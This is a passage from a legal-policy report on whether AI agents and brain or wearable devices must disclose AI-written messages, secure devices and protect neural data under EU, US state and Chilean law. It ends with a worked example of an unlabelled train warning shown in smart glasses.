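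In its guidelines, the European Commission asks agents to disclose that they are AI, and also who they are acting for, whenever they are reasonably likely to meet a person. If companies followed this advice, recipients would learn much of what they currently can't find out from a message. However, the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing that people are dealing with an AI, so a court might not require agents to name anyone. The Commission also suggests that agents prove their identity where feasible, for example with credentials stored in the EU's planned digital wallets.

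The Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, but not tests in real-world conditions. A developer whose test agent wrote to strangers in the EU might therefore struggle to rely on the exemption.

State laws in the US are narrower and depend on the setting. According to DLA Piper (2026), a seller in Utah must disclose that it is using generative AI if a customer asks, while members of regulated professions must disclose this at the start of high-risk conversations. Maine forbids businesses to let a chatbot pass as human in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer. A 2019 California law prohibits using undisclosed bots to deceive people into buying something or voting a certain way.

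Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027, though *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives 1 October 2026 for Connecticut. New York's law requires periodic reminders that the user isn't talking to a human (Cooley, *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads*, 2025). These laws often wouldn't cover an assistant in a pair of glasses. Washington's, for example, excludes systems used only for customer service or productivity (National Law Review, *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law*, 2026).

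Disclosure may also achieve less than legislators hope, given how little difference labels made to the persuasiveness of policy messages.

### Who has to secure the device?

For years the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, only recommended cybersecurity measures. Schroder and colleagues explain that a 2022 law made them compulsory for new devices by adding section 524B to the main US statute on food, drugs and medical devices. A company applying to sell a connected device must now give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, show that it can supply updates, and list the device's software components.

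The section covers devices that can connect to the internet, which the FDA's 2025 guidance interprets to include devices with Bluetooth or other radio links. Most new brain implants would qualify. But the section covers applications to market a device, not requests to begin a clinical trial, so it does not directly cover the experimental implants that people have today. The FDA still recommends that trial sponsors submit some security information. The section also does not cover implants approved before the law took effect in March 2023, unless the maker changes them enough to need a new application.

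The EU's medical device regulation requires manufacturers to build in protection against unauthorised access. It puts implants that stimulate the brain in the highest risk class. Medical devices that only monitor the body can fall into a lower class, according to Schroder and colleagues.

Whether a consumer product counts as a medical device depends largely on what the maker says it is for. In 2024 the FDA authorised software that turns Apple's AirPods Pro earphones into hearing aids, and that software is a medical device. Ordinary smart glasses are sold without medical claims. Many headbands that record brain activity are sold for relaxation or concentration, and the FDA generally does not enforce its device rules against low-risk wellness products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *BCI Technical and Policy Recommendations to Mitigate Privacy Risks* confirms that many consumer brain-computer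 interfaces need no FDA approval.

Such products are therefore mostly outside section 524B. Some other US rules apply to them, including a California law that requires "reasonable" security in connected devices, but these rules are much less detailed.

The gap is smaller in Europe. Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required basic security in internet-connected devices and many wearables. The Cyber Resilience Act will add broader duties in December 2027, including security updates. The Act excludes medical devices because they have their own regulation.

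The EU also applies its medical device regulation to equipment that sends electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the maker sells it for a non-medical purpose such as gaming. A headband that only records brain activity for the same game is exempt. This is one of the few cases where the law is stricter about writing to the brain than reading from it. The rule depends on the physical method, so it does not cover a headset that influences its wearer with light and sound.

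### Do privacy laws cover messages sent to the brain?

Privacy laws mostly protect information that comes out of the brain. Mathews and Kim (2026), in *When Thoughts Go Digital*, describe four US states that have added neural data to their privacy laws. Colorado was first, in 2024, and requires companies to get consent before collecting it and to keep it secure. California, Connecticut and Montana followed with similar protections.

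California's law covers information "generated by measuring the activity" of a consumer's nervous system. A message sent to a visual implant isn't generated that way, so the law doesn't regulate it. If the implant recorded the brain's response, the law would cover that recording.

Meta's display glasses come with a wristband that senses electrical signals in the wearer's muscles, so that small finger movements can control the display. California's definition may cover what the wristband senses, because it includes the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Connecticut's probably doesn't, because it includes only the brain and spinal cord. Oddly, neither definition covers the words that the glasses show the wearer.

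In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, a federal bill that would require the FTC to study neural data and recommend rules. It would not create new rights for users. The bill's definition of neurotechnology includes devices that stimulate the nervous system, so the study could cover sending signals to the nervous system as well as recording from it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

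Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special legal protection for "brain activity" and information derived from it. The protection for brain activity could apply to a device that alters it, but the only well-known ruling concerns the information. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that recorded his brain activity and stored the data on the company's servers. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine whether the headset complied with the law.

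UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation covers devices that change brain activity as well as ones that record it. In it, UNESCO asks governments to protect freedom of thought and prevent manipulation, but its 194 member states are not legally required to comply.

The Future of Privacy Forum's more practical suggestion is that devices use a light or sound to show when they are recording or altering brain activity. Users would then at least know that some of what they are experiencing might come from the device.

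### Do people need new "neurorights"?

In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four new or expanded human rights, which they called cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and others have campaigned for a similar list that includes a right to free will. Supporters argue that existing rights date from a time when people could reach another person's thoughts only through words and behaviour. International law already protects freedom of thought absolutely, but courts have rarely had to decide what that means. An explicit right would give courts something to apply before the technology becomes common.

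Critics reply that the existing rights are general enough. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects "mental integrity". The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz argues that campaigners have not worked out the new rights carefully and that developing the existing ones would be better. Adding a right can even weaken the older ones if courts conclude that they must not have provided the same protection. The physician Joseph Fins has warned that Chile's approach could obstruct research that would help people with brain injuries, some of whom cannot consent themselves.

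Girardi's case partly supports both sides. The court relied on the new wording, as supporters had hoped. But Girardi complained that a company had kept his personal data without proper consent, and a strong ordinary privacy law could have dealt with that.

Ienca and Andorno's right to mental integrity would forbid someone to manipulate a person's neural signals directly, without permission and with harmful results. A stranger who hijacks a brain stimulator would violate this right, but existing laws on assault and computer crime would probably cover that case too. The right would not cover an assistant that has its user's permission to write to their brain and then misleads them. A broader right against any unwanted change in brain activity would go too far, because every sentence a person hears changes their brain. For authorized assistants, specific duties to label messages and keep a record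 of them would probably help more than a new right.

### An unlabelled message in smart glasses

Suppose a passenger in Dublin is wearing smart glasses when the words "Do not board the train" appear in the lens. The railway sent the message using an AI agent it bought from a software company. The message isn't labeled as AI-written, and no employee read it before it was sent.

| Who | Duty in the EU | Does it apply? |
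|---|---|---|
| Software company | Make sure the passenger knows it is an AI | Yes, if the passenger can reply to the agent |
| Software company | Add a machine-readable mark | Unclear for such a short text |
| Railway | Label AI text published on matters of public interest | Probably only if it published the warning to the public |
| Maker of the glasses | Secure the glasses | Yes |
| Maker of the glasses | Label or mark the message | No, if it only passes the message on |
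| Passenger | None | – |

The software company has the main duty, but the missing label does not prove that it broke the law. The European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, so a notice given when the passenger signed up for alerts might suffice. But it recommends reminders in some riskier settings, including sensitive or immersive ones. A vague notice that a service "uses AI" would not be enough, particularly if the same lens also showed messages from the railway's human staff.

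The company could argue that the labelling duty does not apply, because it covers systems capable of a two-way exchange and this agent only sends alerts and cannot respond to passengers. A weaker defence is that the message obviously came from an AI. That exception applies only if an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that an AI was involved, and a plain sentence from a railway could easily have come from an employee.

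The marking duty exempts very short outputs, such as single words and labels on a screen. A five-word message might or might not qualify. Even if the message were marked, the mark would not directly help the passenger, because it is meant for software.

If the glasses maker's own built-in assistant had written the warning, the maker would be the provider and would have the software company's duties. If the railway had instead drawn a realistic "Cancelled" sign over the real departures board, the image would probably count as a deepfake, and the railway would have to label it. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

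The manipulation ban would probably not apply even if the warning were false, because missing a train is rarely a significant harm. It might apply if the railway used the agent to frighten passengers into a ruinous purchase.

The passenger would have less protection in Utah. The state's general rule covers consumer transactions and requires disclosure only when the customer asks, so the railway would not have to tell a passenger who didn't think to ask that it was using an AI.

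None of these duties would stop a criminal who hacked the glasses and sent the same five words. Fraud and computer crime laws would apply, but someone would first have to work out who sent the message.
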